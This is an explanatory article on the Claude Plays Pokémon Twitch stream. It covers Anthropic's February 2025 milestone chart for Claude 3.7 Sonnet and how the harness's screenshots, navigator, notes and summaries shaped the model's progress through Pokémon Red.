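# Claude Plays Pokémon: the February 2025 launch with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the design of its harness

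## The February 2025 launch and what Anthropic said it showed

Claude Plays Pokémon is a livestream on the video game streaming site Twitch in which Claude, the AI company Anthropic's language model, plays the Game Boy game Pokémon Red. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee who helps business customers build on the company's models, made it as a side project. The stream went public in February 2025, the same week Anthropic released a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic also published a chart of how far that model and its predecessors had got in the game. The best of these models had won three of the eight badges. A Claude model first finished Pokémon Red on the stream in May 2026, according to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*.

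Pokémon Red, a game that children can finish, came out in Japan in 1996 and elsewhere in 1998. The player controls a boy who leaves his home in Pallet Town, gets his first creature from the local professor, and travels on foot through forests, caves and towns. The player catches more creatures, called Pokémon, and trains them in turn-based battles. Eight of the towns have a gym, whose leader gives a badge to any player who wins. A player with all eight badges can challenge the Elite Four, a series of stronger trainers at the end of the game. Much of the difficulty lies outside the battles, in getting through mazes such as the early cave Mt. Moon and in working out whom to talk to, or what to fetch, before the next road opens.

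A language model by itself takes in text or images and writes text back. To play a game, it has to work as an agent, repeating a loop of choosing an action and seeing the result until the task is finished. In a talk to developers, *Claude plays Pokemon*, Hershey described Claude deciding to speak to the character's mother, pressing the A button, seeing a dialogue box open, concluding that the press worked and carrying on. The software that runs this loop and supplies the model with inputs, tools and memory is called a harness or scaffolding. The model needs memory because its context window limits how much text it can take into account at once. This limit is measured in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The blogger michaelyliu6, in *Claude Plays Pokemon*, gives Claude's window as 200,000 tokens. A playthrough soon exceeds that, so the harness has to keep condensing the record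 of earlier play.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet added extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts. Anthropic published the Pokémon chart in the research post that introduced this mode, *Claude's extended thinking* (2025). The company stressed that extended thinking uses the same model and gives it more time, and that users can switch the mode on or off, which matters for reading the chart.

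### From side project to launch week

Hershey described the project's origins in an interview for MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025). Before he started, a colleague at Anthropic had connected Claude to the game as a quick test. Hershey was working with customers who were building agents, wanted to practise building them himself, and picked the most enjoyable task he could think of. He began in June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, and wrote several agent frameworks for it. He also tried published ones, including Voyager, a 2023 NVIDIA project that played Minecraft, but in the end he wanted to build his own in order to understand it.

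For most of a year, the audience was Anthropic's own staff. Hershey ran a Slack channel where he posted clips of Claude's progress and joked that he was its social media manager. In Inc.'s *Anthropic’s Newest AI Wants to Be a Pokémon Master* (2025), Dianne Penn, who leads research on Anthropic's product team, recalls more colleagues joining each time Claude caught a Pokémon or won a battle.

Hershey considered opening the project to the public in October 2024, when Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name. He decided against it because the model was still "pretty bad" and made so little progress that the project would have been a 12-hour experiment. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he thought viewers could see meaningful progress, and colleagues were already celebrating wins over gym leaders. He was more modest about a month after launch, when he described 3.7 in Engadget's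 *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* as the first version where "you could squint and see signs of life."

The research post appeared on Monday, 24 February 2025. The stream began the following afternoon, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is playing Pokémon on Twitch*. Inc. reports that Hershey and a small team hurriedly put the stream together after learning that the announcement would include the Pokémon results. Viewers watched new attempts from the beginning of the game, while the play behind the chart had taken place earlier, inside the company.

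### Reading the milestone chart

The horizontal axis shows the number of actions. The vertical axis lists milestones in the order of the game: items to collect, areas to reach, and bosses to beat. Each Sonnet model has its own line, which rises when the model reaches a new milestone and stays flat otherwise.

Julian Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, an essay from the first weeks of the stream, describes an action as one full turn of the model, often several paragraphs of reasoning followed by a decision to send some input to the game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 35,000 actions to reach its third badge, which Bradshaw roughly estimates at 140 hours. The other models stopped long before that.

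| Model | Furthest point | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.0 Sonnet | Never left the first house | Anthropic |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Left the house and wandered; by another account, also left Pallet Town | MLOps Community; Inc. |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Viridian Forest, before the first badge | Inc. |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Third badge, from Lt. Surge in Vermilion City | Anthropic; michaelyliu6 |

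Press accounts disagree about the second row. Kowatek writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to leave the player's home, but almost certainly confused it with Claude 3.0 Sonnet, the model to which Anthropic attributes that failure. Hershey says outright that 3.5 got out of the house. Another news story, *Anthropic’s AI agent Claude is playing Pokémon* (2025), reports Anthropic's complaint that 3.5 tried to run from almost every battle, which strongly suggests that it had left the house.

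The accounts that trace back to Hershey differ on a smaller point. On the podcast, he described getting a starter Pokémon as an advance the October model made over the June one. In Inc.'s version, the June model had already caught a Pokémon and left Pallet Town, and players can't leave Pallet Town without a starter. He may have been speaking loosely, or the June model may have done better on a later version of the harness. Either way, both models stalled before the first gym, so the chart's main contrast still holds.

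The lowest line on the chart is weak evidence about whether that model could have planned a long journey, because a model that gets stuck in the first room has failed at a convention of old video games. The way out is to stand on a mat and press down, and nothing on the screen makes that obvious. One commenter under Bradshaw's essay recalled getting stuck in the same room at the age of eight or nine, and the makers of a later remake redrew the mat so that it stuck out.

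### What the chart leaves open

The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the earlier models is large, and nobody has seriously disputed it. The cause is less clear, because Anthropic credits both extended thinking and agent training, and the new model differed from the old ones in both. Extended thinking can be turned off, but Anthropic published no run of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without it. A result close to the October model's would have suggested that extended thinking made the difference, while one near the third badge would have suggested that the training did.

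Anthropic's people were less careful elsewhere. Inc. reports that Hershey called the new Pokémon skills a direct result of extended thinking. Other launch material, quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *AI can't beat Pokémon*, also attributed the breakthrough to that mode, which supposedly let the model plan ahead, remember its objectives and adapt when a strategy failed.

In a later talk, however, Hershey presented thinking between tool calls (between one action in the game and the next) as an improvement that came with Claude 4. He said earlier models would write a terrible plan for the whole game in their first message, then fail at the name-entry screen. Viewers of the 2025 stream did see Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a paragraph before each move, but some of that text may have been ordinary output, which any older model could also have produced. If so, extended thinking is less likely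 to have been the main cause, and training looks like the better explanation.

Luck could also have affected the results. Anthropic drew one line per model and did not give the number of runs behind it or how much the results varied. Chance plays a large part in Pokémon Red, from wild encounters to the outcome of attacks, and a single wrong belief can delay a model for days. The stream provides a rough check, since its second attempt had two badges when it ended at around 35,000 actions, compared with three on the chart. That is close enough to make the published result believable, though the gap suggests that a difference of one badge means little.

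Anthropic also did not publish what the runs cost. According to Summify's summary of another Hershey interview, the model received up to 100,000 tokens of text per turn. If all 35,000 actions had reached that limit, the total would have been 3.5 billion tokens, or about $10,500 at the $3 per million input tokens Anthropic then charged, before output and any discount. The true figure was probably lower, but still high enough to help explain why nobody ran each model twenty times.

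The most serious gap in Anthropic's post concerns the harness. Anthropic wrote that it had equipped Claude with basic memory, the pixels of the screen, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around. It did not mention that the harness also read facts from the game's memory and gave them to Claude as text, which Hershey described on the podcast. More important, the post does not make clear whether the older models used the same harness. Hershey said that he had kept reworking the software with each release and had removed a lot of complexity over time. If Anthropic reran all the models on the February 2025 version, the chart compares only the models. If it reused results from June and October, each line reflects both a model and the harness Hershey had at the time, and some of the improvement is due to his changes.

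There is reason to take the second possibility seriously. Latent Space's *How Claude 3.7 Plays Pokémon* likens the project to Voyager but adds that Voyager's gains had more to do with the agent framework than with model quality. A harness can therefore account for a good part of a result. In his talk, Hershey said that he watched the model play, found where it struggled and built a tool for that. Such tools are best suited to the model he was watching. The question was never settled for later models either. In the discussion under *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, readers asked how older versions would do on the newest harness, and the answer was that nobody knew, because the game takes too long and costs too much to serve as a rigorous benchmark.

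### Why Anthropic showed it

Anthropic's argument starts from "action scaling," its term for a model's ability to keep calling functions, respond to changes, and continue until an open-ended task is complete. Extra actions help only if the model can notice that it was wrong. A model that mistakes a wall for a door and keeps walking into it gains nothing from more attempts. This fits Hershey's account to Engadget, in which earlier models would hold a mistaken assumption more or less forever, while 3.7 might waste some hours on it and then move on. Customers had complained of the same problem when using Claude in their own work.

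Alongside the Pokémon result, Anthropic's research post presents results from OSWorld, a test in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Anthropic plotted the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor against the number of steps allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet starts with a fairly small lead, which grows as the number of steps increases. This is what one would expect if the new model makes better use of a long run, and the tasks are much closer to office work than a Game Boy game is. The OSWorld results are the post's best evidence that the Pokémon result reflects something general. The evidence is still only two charts from one company, and the OSWorld chart includes only one older model.

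Hershey's stronger argument was about measurement. He told MLOps Community that most well-known tests of language models, such as the exam-style question sets MMLU and GPQA, present one prompt and mark one response. Few tests check whether a model can take in new information, try something else and make progress, because it is hard to grade ten hours of work. Pokémon makes this easy, since a badge takes about ten hours of play to earn and anyone can check whether the model has it. Penn made a similar argument to The Information, comparing standard benchmarks to judging a person's intelligence from an SAT score. She also told Inc. that the company wanted tests that more people could understand.

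Earlier game-playing systems had mostly learned a single game through huge amounts of practice. The engineer Peter Whidden's Pokémon program, which drew attention in 2023, needed over 50,000 hours of play before it could find its way around. Hershey said that Anthropic had not trained Claude on Pokémon at all, and that he wanted to keep it that way to see how a model copes with an unfamiliar environment. The game was not entirely unfamiliar, though, because Claude already knew the gym leaders and their order, and *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* points out that every large language model has read the walkthroughs. This makes the game a poorer test of discovering what to do, but it still tests persistence and recovery from mistakes, because knowing the plot is not enough to get through Mt. Moon.

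Anthropic ends the post by predicting that the ability to stay focused on open-ended goals will help developers build a wide range of agents. In its other launch material, the company said only that it would "posit" a benefit for real-world problems. That caution is appropriate because a Pokémon run lacks much of what makes real tasks risky. A player who loses a battle wakes up at the last healing centre with badges intact, but an agent that deletes the wrong customer records can't restore them by trying again.

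Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the launch. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, the main announcement, introduced a programming agent alongside the model, listed prices and quoted praise from software firms that build on Claude. It mentioned Pokémon in one sentence. Hershey's job was to help such customers, and he told Engadget that many of them care about how effective Claude is as an agent. This commercial interest bears on which results the public saw, though it doesn't make the chart wrong. Hershey had a Pokémon-playing Claude to show in October 2024 and held it back because it played badly.

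In launch week he told The Information that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would probably not finish the game, and that finding efficient routes was "not what we're good at yet". About a month later he was unsure how useful Pokémon would remain as an internal benchmark, because a small improvement in skill might let a future model beat the game, and he would then have little left to learn from the test.

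## How Claude saw the screen and controlled the game

Claude played Pokémon Red by repeatedly looking at the screen, reasoning and pressing buttons. The game's battles are turn-based and almost nothing happens while the character stands still, so a player loses little by taking time to think. Summify's *How Claude Plays Pokémon was made*, a summary of Hershey's Latent Space interview, lists the game's tolerance of inaction among his reasons for choosing it. When Hershey spoke to MLOps Community, the stream had been up for about three days and Claude had taken 16,884 actions, or roughly one every 15 seconds.

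### One turn of the loop

At the start of each cycle, the harness builds a prompt from tool definitions, a fixed set of instructions (the system prompt), Claude's own notes, a summary of older play, and the recent conversation. The system prompt is about 1,000 tokens long, according to Summify. Anthropic described it as mostly tips on using the tools, with a few reminders, such as not to trust what Claude already knows about Pokémon.

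Claude then writes out its reasoning and calls a tool. Engadget quotes a passage from the stream in which Claude, on its way to the point (24, 24), has met a wild Zubat and decides to flee to save its resources. The harness passes the call to an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy, and the emulator carries out the button presses. The harness then takes a new screenshot, reads some facts from the emulator's memory, and adds both to the conversation as the result of the call. The next cycle can then start.

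Claude gets no information between one screenshot and the next. As Engadget points out, it can't watch the character walk or hear the bump when he hits a tree. If Claude tries to move four steps right and something blocks the second, it can find out only afterward, by noticing that the character moved less than it intended.

### What Claude received

The screenshot was Claude's least reliable input. A Game Boy screen is 160 by 144 pixels, enough for ten map squares across and nine down, and a person, door or staircase fills only one or two of them. Hershey told Ars Technica, as repeated in Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All*, that Claude was still not very good at understanding what was on the screen and would try to walk into walls.

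*Research Notes*, by an anonymous experimenter who ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on the game, describes the problem in more detail. In the opening bedroom, all three models usually headed straight for the bed or a potted plant, confident that they had found the staircase. They then typically wandered for 50 to 70 actions before finding the real stairs more or less by accident. When asked to draw a text map of Viridian Forest while standing in tall grass, Claude drew an almost solid block of forest.

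To compensate, the harness overlaid the picture with a grid of coordinates so that Claude could refer to particular squares. It coloured squares red if the character couldn't enter them and cyan if it could. Hershey told Engadget that he had left much of the programming, including the overlay, to Anthropic's coding agent.

The third input was the game-state text, which gave the character's location and coordinates, the rival's name, the money and badges won so far, and the items in the bag with their quantities. It also listed each Pokémon's level, remaining health and moves, and how many times it could still use each move. On one screen from Mt. Moon, the text placed the character at (5, 8) on the first basement floor with $2,351, the first gym's badge and a level-20 Wartortle at 28 of 59 health points. The game never displays the coordinates, and a human player would have to open several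 menus to see the rest.

Hershey told Engadget that he added the memory reading to make Claude less likely to get confused when it misread the screen. Without the line giving the current location, according to *Research Notes*, models would invent a location and act on it. Even with it, they sometimes argued that the line must be wrong, until the system prompt included a stern warning that it came directly from the game's memory. On the stream, Claude once mistook Cerulean City's gym for a burgled house elsewhere in town and decided that the memory reading was wrong.

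Anthropic's launch post left out this text and called the picture "screen pixel input." That is a poor description, because software had already used the game's own data to mark on the image where the character could walk, so Claude didn't have to work this out from the pixels.

On the podcast, Hershey called the game-state text "pretty minor." But *Research Notes*, which describes adding such aids to a simpler harness, calls the overlay perhaps the "biggest dirty secret" of these runs, because the models could barely get around without it. The experimenter published no counts of progress with and without each aid, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, models that walk into red squares even with the overlay would be unlikely to do better without it.

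Anthropic's description later changed. In 2026, it showed a newer model finishing the remake Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, and wrote in the caption that earlier models had needed "a complex helper harness." *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* quotes this caption.

### Buttons and the navigator

Claude had two tools for controlling the game and a third for editing its notes. The first control tool pressed the A, B, start, select and four direction buttons. Claude sent a list of presses, which could also include pauses, and the emulator carried them out in order. A longer list saved time, but if a wild Pokémon appeared halfway along a path, the remaining presses went into the battle menu.

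With the second tool, the navigator, Claude gave the coordinates of a square on the current screen. The harness then checked which squares were walkable, worked out the shortest route and pressed the direction buttons. Claude received a confirmation with the usual screenshot and text. If the target lay outside the walkable area or no route led to it, the tool returned an error with the reason, and Claude had to pick another target or press the buttons itself.

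Hershey told MLOps Community that Claude had a poor sense of where it was relative to its destination. To walk somewhere with the buttons, a player has to locate the character and the target, work out how many presses to make in each direction, and allow for obstacles. With the navigator, Claude only had to locate the target. According to Summify, prompting hadn't solved the problem, and Claude struggled even with "the middle of the screen," which is roughly where the character always stands.

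He also called the navigator the only real simplification he had made for Claude, but the overlay mattered too, because the navigator was of little use without it. *Research Notes* describes an experiment with a version of the tool. At first, Claude hardly ever used it, and used it badly when it did, because the screenshot had no coordinates and Claude couldn't tell which square was which. Adding the grid fixed that, but Claude still used the navigator only now and then. The experimenter came to see it mainly as a way to make the game less tedious to watch, though it occasionally got the model past a small obstacle.

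Claude's pathfinding tool could only plot routes to places visible on the screen. Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* compares the harness with that of Gemini Plays Pokémon, an independent developer's stream, and rates Claude's tool as arguably the better one. That is true over a few squares, but Gemini's tool could cross a whole map that the model had already explored, while Claude had to choose a new target every few steps. In a maze, Claude therefore still had to decide which way to go, the part it found hardest.

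### Walking to a door

The following example uses invented coordinates, which increase to the right and downwards on the grid. Claude's team is hurt, and Claude is trying to enter a Pokémon Center, the building in each town where a nurse heals the player's Pokémon.

1. Claude receives a screenshot of a street and a building. The walls are red and the street is cyan. The text places the character at (12, 20) and gives the first Pokémon 10 of 36 health points.
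2. Claude reasons that the building is the Pokémon Center and that its door is at (15, 17). It calls the navigator with (15, 18), the square just below the door.
3. The harness finds a route and presses right three times and up twice. Claude receives a confirmation, a new screenshot, and text that places the character at (15, 18).
4. Claude calls the button tool with a single press of up. The character steps through the door, and the location in the text changes from the name of the town to that of the Pokémon Center.

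Suppose that Claude mistakes a stretch of wall at (12, 17) for the door. If it sends the navigator to that square, it gets an error. If it picks the square below, (12, 18), the navigator takes the character there, because that square is ordinary street. Claude then presses up, and the coordinates stay the same. This shows that the character didn't move, but not where the real door is. The overlay marks where the character can walk, but Claude has to work out what each object is.

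Claude made a similar mistake on the stream in Cerulean City. It wrote in its notes that it was at the entrance of the Pokémon Center when it was in front of an ordinary house. It realised the mistake a few actions later, after it had tried and failed to go in.

Other mistakes lasted much longer. *Research Notes* describes models that mistook open ground for a building and walked up and down looking for its door, or tried to enter a real building from every side. After about 200 actions, a model might suddenly report seeing the door and walk straight in. Telling the models in the prompt that doors are at the bottom of buildings helped a lot, although a few buildings in the game have doors elsewhere.

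The same weakness may have ended one of the stream's runs. At one point in the game, the player has to cut down a particular small tree to continue. Trees block the character whether or not they can be cut down, so a map of walkable squares doesn't show which one to cut. According to *Research Notes*, Claude couldn't tell this tree from the ones around it, though it had cut down more isolated ones.

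### The public starter code

Hershey published a small version of the harness. Its description, titled *Claude plays Pokemon* like his talk, calls it a minimal implementation. One file runs the agent, another controls the PyBoy emulator, and a third reads the game's memory. It uses the loop described above and stops after ten steps by default. Users have to supply their own copy of the game and pay for access to Claude.

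Even this version gives Claude some game information as text. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* lists the money, badges, coordinates, team and any dialogue on the screen. This version differs from the stream mainly in the drawings on the screenshot and the extra model call that reviews Claude's notes.

| Part of the harness | Stream, early 2025 | Starter code |
|---|---|---|
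| Screenshot and game-state text | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinates on the screenshot | Yes | No |
| Walkable squares in colour | Yes | No |
| Navigator | Yes | Yes, but the user has to switch it on |
| Critic | Yes | No |

*Research Notes* started from this code and ended up adding all three missing parts. It also found that models differed in how they handled the format of the inputs. Claude worked well with the starter's arrangement, in which the tool result holds about seven separate pieces of text and an image. Gemini took in the image reliably only when the text came first, as a single block. o3 often overlooked information in a tool result, so for o3 that information went in a separate message. A harness that works well for Claude may therefore put another company's model at a disadvantage, even if both receive the same facts.

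### Changes up to the Opus 4.7 run

Hershey kept adjusting the tools as new models arrived. According to a list of changes that Levine quotes in an online discussion, he extended the navigator to water for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The character can cross water once a Pokémon has learned to surf. Hershey also made the navigator recognize the side entrances of gatehouses, which it had apparently treated as impassable.

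Another change dealt with spin tiles, floor arrows in some mazes that send the character sliding in a fixed direction. The navigator had been routing Claude across them by accident, and Claude could not tell what had happened. Hershey marked the tiles off limits to the navigator and made the harness wait until the character stopped moving before it took the next screenshot.

According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025), these changes made the maze in the Team Rocket Hideout easier but not trivial. They may also have caused a problem, because the overlay now showed spin tiles as obstacles. At one spot, two of those tiles were the only way forward. Claude stood next to them dozens of times but seemed to notice them fewer than five times. The same account attributes this to Claude's attention, since Claude knew its goal lay in the other direction, but the new marking can't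 have helped.

By then the model's vision had improved a lot. Opus 4.5 had no trouble finding doors and recognised gyms and Pokémon Centers as soon as they appeared, so the mistake in the example above had largely disappeared. It still overlooked things it wasn't looking for, and once spent about four days circling a gym while the tree it needed to cut was in plain view.

Opus 4.7, which finished the game in May 2026, had two new visual tools. One let it zoom in on part of the screen, and the other let it save screenshots, or pieces of them, for later reference. Zooming is known to help language models notice details, even though it adds no information. Hershey probably added the zoom tool because Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both got stuck in Victory Road, the last cave before the Elite Four, where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. Opus 4.5 couldn't make out the switches, and 4.6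 often treated them as decoration.

In the end, Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming, but it used the zoom elsewhere, such as to read the direction of the arrows in the Team Rocket Hideout. In Cerulean City, Claude mistook the Pokémon Center for a shop because of its blue roof, and later used a saved screenshot to correct itself. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, mentions support for higher-resolution images, but this probably explains little of the improvement, because a Game Boy screen has only about 23,000 pixels.

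Claude could also send longer lists of button presses in one action. Hershey had previously kept them short to limit mistakes. Claude could press A several times in a row in menus and conversations, so running from a wild Pokémon took fewer actions and used less of the context window. This makes action counts hard to compare with those of earlier runs.

By the time of this run, Hershey had removed the critic, much of the general advice in the prompt, and hints about how to interpret the visuals. Walkable squares were still highlighted, even in Rock Tunnel, a cave that is almost completely dark until a Pokémon lights it with the move Flash. Claude could therefore see where to walk without Flash, but when it had trouble finding the way through, it left to get the move anyway.

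## How the harness kept notes and summarized past play

Claude took 16,884 actions in the stream's first three days. Its context window of 200,000 tokens had room for fewer than 12 tokens per action, about enough for one short sentence, and each action also returned a screenshot.

As Lance Martin explains in Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Claude keeps nothing between calls. If the harness leaves an event out of the prompt, Claude can't know it happened.

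A larger context window would have helped less than one might expect. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) describes "context rot," a decline in how accurately models recall information as the prompt grows. It attributes this partly to the way a language model relates every token to every other. A prompt of n tokens contains n² such pairs, so doubling its length quadruples them. Models have also seen more short texts than long ones in training. A short prompt with the right facts can therefore work better than a complete record.

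### A summary every 30 actions

After every 30 or so actions, the harness prompted Claude to write a detailed summary of recent progress, including discoveries, battles, changes to the team and current objectives. It then cleared the conversation and started a new one with the summary as Claude's first message, and Claude continued playing from there. Hershey told MLOps Community that the record "accordions," growing with each action and shrinking with each summary.

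At that rate, 16,884 actions would produce roughly 560 summaries, or one every seven or eight minutes. A run of 35,000 actions, like the one on Anthropic's chart, would produce nearly 1,200.

Accounts differ on what triggered a summary. Hershey described the cycle as 30 actions more than once, while Summify gives the limit as 30 messages. Claude's tool call and the harness's reply are separate messages, so 30 messages would cover only about 15 actions and double the number of summaries. Hershey's own words are better evidence than Summify's text, which is an automatic summary of his interview with Latent Space. The article reposted by Guild of Scientific Troubadours says Claude summarized when the context window was full. That is hard to reconcile with a limit of 30 actions, which would fill the window only if each one used more than 6,600 tokens.

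Each summary drew on the previous one and the latest actions, so a detail from the day before survived only if every summary since had repeated it. If each summary had a 99% chance of keeping a particular detail, the chance of it surviving 100 summaries, or about half a day of play, would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real summaries don't drop details at random, and Claude was more likely to keep what looked important. But it had to judge importance at the time, and in Pokémon Red a blocked road may not matter until ten hours later. Anthropic's engineers also warn that overly aggressive summarization, which they call compaction, can remove details whose importance only becomes apparent later.

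A summary could also preserve mistakes. In the earlier example, Claude mistook a stretch of wall at (12, 17) for a door. If Claude recorded it as a locked door in its summary, the next conversation would start with that claim but without the screenshot that might have disproved it.

Summaries also hide how long things take. According to *Research Notes*, models have no real sense of time or of how hard a task was, so they often fail to record the solution to a puzzle that held them up for a long time. A summary can also reduce twenty failed attempts to a single line. Hershey said that Claude had trouble "really having a great sense of what it's tried so far," as one would expect of a player who sees only the last few minutes in full.

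### The knowledge base

Hershey found that trying to keep everything important in the summaries made them bloated, so he gave Claude a knowledge base for facts it would need over a longer period. On the early stream, the knowledge base had sections for current status, game progress, current objectives and inventory. Claude used its third tool to add, edit or delete sections.

The harness included the whole knowledge base in every prompt, separately from the conversation, so clearing the conversation didn't affect it. An entry stayed word for word until Claude changed it, but a fact in a summary could be lost when the summary was rewritten every 30 actions. Hershey's example of a suitable entry was that electric attacks work well against water Pokémon. Claude also recorded more temporary information there, such as which Pokémon were hurt, where it had found the shops in a town, and what it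 planned to do next.

But a wrong entry lasted as long as a correct one. The character has to walk down to board the S.S. Anne, a ship in Vermilion City. Claude had come across an instruction to go "up the gangplank" and wrote, in effect, that it should try pressing up near the ship. According to *Research Notes*, this made an already long search for the ship worse. Claude also recorded the burgled house in Cerulean City as explored, though it had never looked at the back half. The way onward was in that half, and Claude spent days failing to find it. Without the note, it might have searched the house again.

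Claude 3.7 Sonnet's notes were in its prompt, but *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* describes the model as a diligent note-taker that rarely seemed to consult them. Viewers would guess each time whether it would read its notes, and which part.

Anthropic's engineers gave a much more favorable account in 2025. They described Claude keeping exact tallies over thousands of steps, noting for example that its Pikachu had gained eight of a targeted ten levels, and resuming a dungeon from its notes after the conversation had been cleared. Claude may well have done all this at times, but none of the four models that had followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the stream by then had got any further in the story. Good notes were therefore either less common than the engineers suggested or not enough by themselves.

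Later, an independent experimenter tried to limit the damage from bad notes by changing the instructions. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a harness that summarized every 20 turns and gave the model a single page of notes, which it had to rewrite in full whenever it changed anything. In an early run, a small model wrote that all movement directions failed. It then relied on this note over the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until the experimenter abandoned the run. The experimenter then revised the prompt to describe the notes as "past guesses" and to tell models to test any claim that the game had frozen.

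Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model that finished FireRed, later played part of that game on the same harness. Early on, it bumped into a ledge, found a way around and wrote down that the character could cross ledges only downwards. The note remained through dozens of summaries, and Claude never tried to climb a ledge again. Hershey's knowledge base was supposed to work this way, but here the experimenter had not given Claude any sections to fill in, so Claude made up its own headings for the team, items, milestones and critical information.

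### The critic

On the early stream, the harness called a second Claude model after each summary to review the knowledge base. This model checked for contradictions, outdated entries and missing details, and returned its comments to the Claude that was playing, which could correct its notes. The reviews ran once every 30 actions and added about 3% to the number of model calls.

This kind of review can catch an objective that Claude has already completed, or two entries that give different locations for the same building. It is less likely to catch the S.S. Anne mistake, because the instruction to press up didn't contradict anything else in the notes. The critic would have had to see that pressing up kept failing, but the harness had just cleared the conversation that showed this.

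The *Research Notes* experimenter built a critic with a wider job. It too ran whenever the harness summarized the conversation, but it looked for signs that the player was stuck and offered hints. Its instructions listed common ways of failing and could include advice on how to direct the player. This sometimes got the player out of a pointless loop. Occasionally the critic accepted a false belief from the conversation and passed it back to the player as advice. The experimenter thought the critic helped more than it hurt, but gave no counts.

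The stream's critic also seems to have taken on a wider role over time. In the comments on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a co-author recalls that the critic regularly analysed Claude's actions and tried to keep it from getting stuck.

### From sections to files and screenshots

Hershey told MLOps Community that he wasn't sure the knowledge base was the best way to manage memory, and he soon replaced it. After the second public run, Claude got short-term and long-term text files that it could edit, store and archive. A regular viewer quoted in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* called this a pretty good memory system and thought it improved navigation. The viewer added that no memory system could help if Claude wrongly decided it had reached a goal and deleted the notes about it, as it did with its notes on Mt. Moon.

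The files became much more useful when Claude Opus 4.5 took over in late 2025. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, the model could usually repeat a journey if it had written down how to make it. In the Safari Zone, a large park, it collected the move Surf but left behind an item that it needed for another move, Strength. When it had to go back for the item much later, its notes helped it get there quickly. It still depended heavily on the quality of its notes, and one false assumption in them could hold it up for days. The same account compares Claude to a person who can't form new memories and constantly writes notes to keep track of life.

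Opus 4.6 had trouble deciding which notes to keep. One viewer recalls that it wrote down what a floor switch in Victory Road looked like, which helped it with later boulder puzzles, but later deleted the description while tidying its files.

Opus 4.7 could save screenshots, which partly solved this problem. A screenshot keeps details that Claude missed or didn't think worth describing in a written note. But Claude still had to choose which screenshots to save and remember to look at them. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* judges that the saved screenshots helped a little but did not determine the run's outcome.

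### Removing help as the models improved

In *Agent Harness Design*, Martin compares the notes of two models after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files and was still in the second town. It mostly wrote down what characters in the game had told it, and two of its files said nearly the same thing about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had earned three badges and kept ten files, sorted into directories. One file contained lessons from the model's failures: beat a Bellsprout before it can put the team to sleep, throw away unneeded items before a dungeon because the bag holds only 20, and try every entrance to a maze of spin tiles. The model also recorded which stretch of one wall it had confirmed to be solid.

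The difference in the quality of the notes is obvious, but the badges don't show how much the notes mattered, because Opus 4.6 also saw the screen better and gave up sooner on things that weren't working. Martin also doesn't say whether both models had the same tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out before the stream had file-based memory, so its 31 files must come from another version of the harness or a later rerun.

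Anthropic has cleaner evidence from BrowseComp, a test in which an agent searches the web for hard-to-find answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its budget for summarizing past work, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. The newer models may also have been better at searching, but Sonnet 4.5's flat score suggests that a model has to be able to write a useful summary before a larger summarization budget helps. In a related test, giving Sonnet 4.5 a folder for its notes raised its score from 60.4% to 67.2%, so it could still benefit from another form of memory.

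Martin's advice is to keep asking, "what can I stop doing?", because a harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and these go out of date. In another agent that Anthropic built, Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so the developers added resets that cleared the window. Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, which made the resets unnecessary.

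Hershey, whom Martin thanks for discussing the article's ideas, had moved towards this approach on Pokémon by the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Summify, he removed what he called "band-aid" instructions, written to correct earlier models' habits, and got better results by giving the newer model more freedom. He had also become less confident that he knew how to tell a model to be intelligent. By Opus 4.5 he had removed a batch of tailored prompts, and by Opus 4.7 the harness no longer included the critic.

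Old instructions take up space and some of the model's attention, and a rule that prevented one model's mistakes may hinder its successor. Hershey once limited Claude's memory files to help prevent mistakes. Such a limit makes sense for a model that fills 31 files with repetition, but it could force a model that takes better notes to discard something useful.

Hershey took away advice and supervision, but over the same period he added the zoom tool, saved screenshots and support for crossing water. These additions let Claude see, store or do more without telling it how to solve a puzzle, so the later harness had simpler instructions but not simpler tools.

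## How well Claude played and how much the harness contributed

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on the public stream than on Anthropic's milestone chart, which showed a third badge after about 35,000 actions. Neither of the first two public runs earned a third badge. The third run did, but it went on for more than 200,000 actions and got no further.

### The public runs of 2025

The first run ended in Cerulean City, the town after Mt. Moon. A viewer commenting on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* recalls that Claude had filled its knowledge base almost entirely with false claims about its progress and what to do next. It kept searching the city's southern wall for a way out. The stream's administrator said "some runs just are cursed" and polled viewers on whether to start again.

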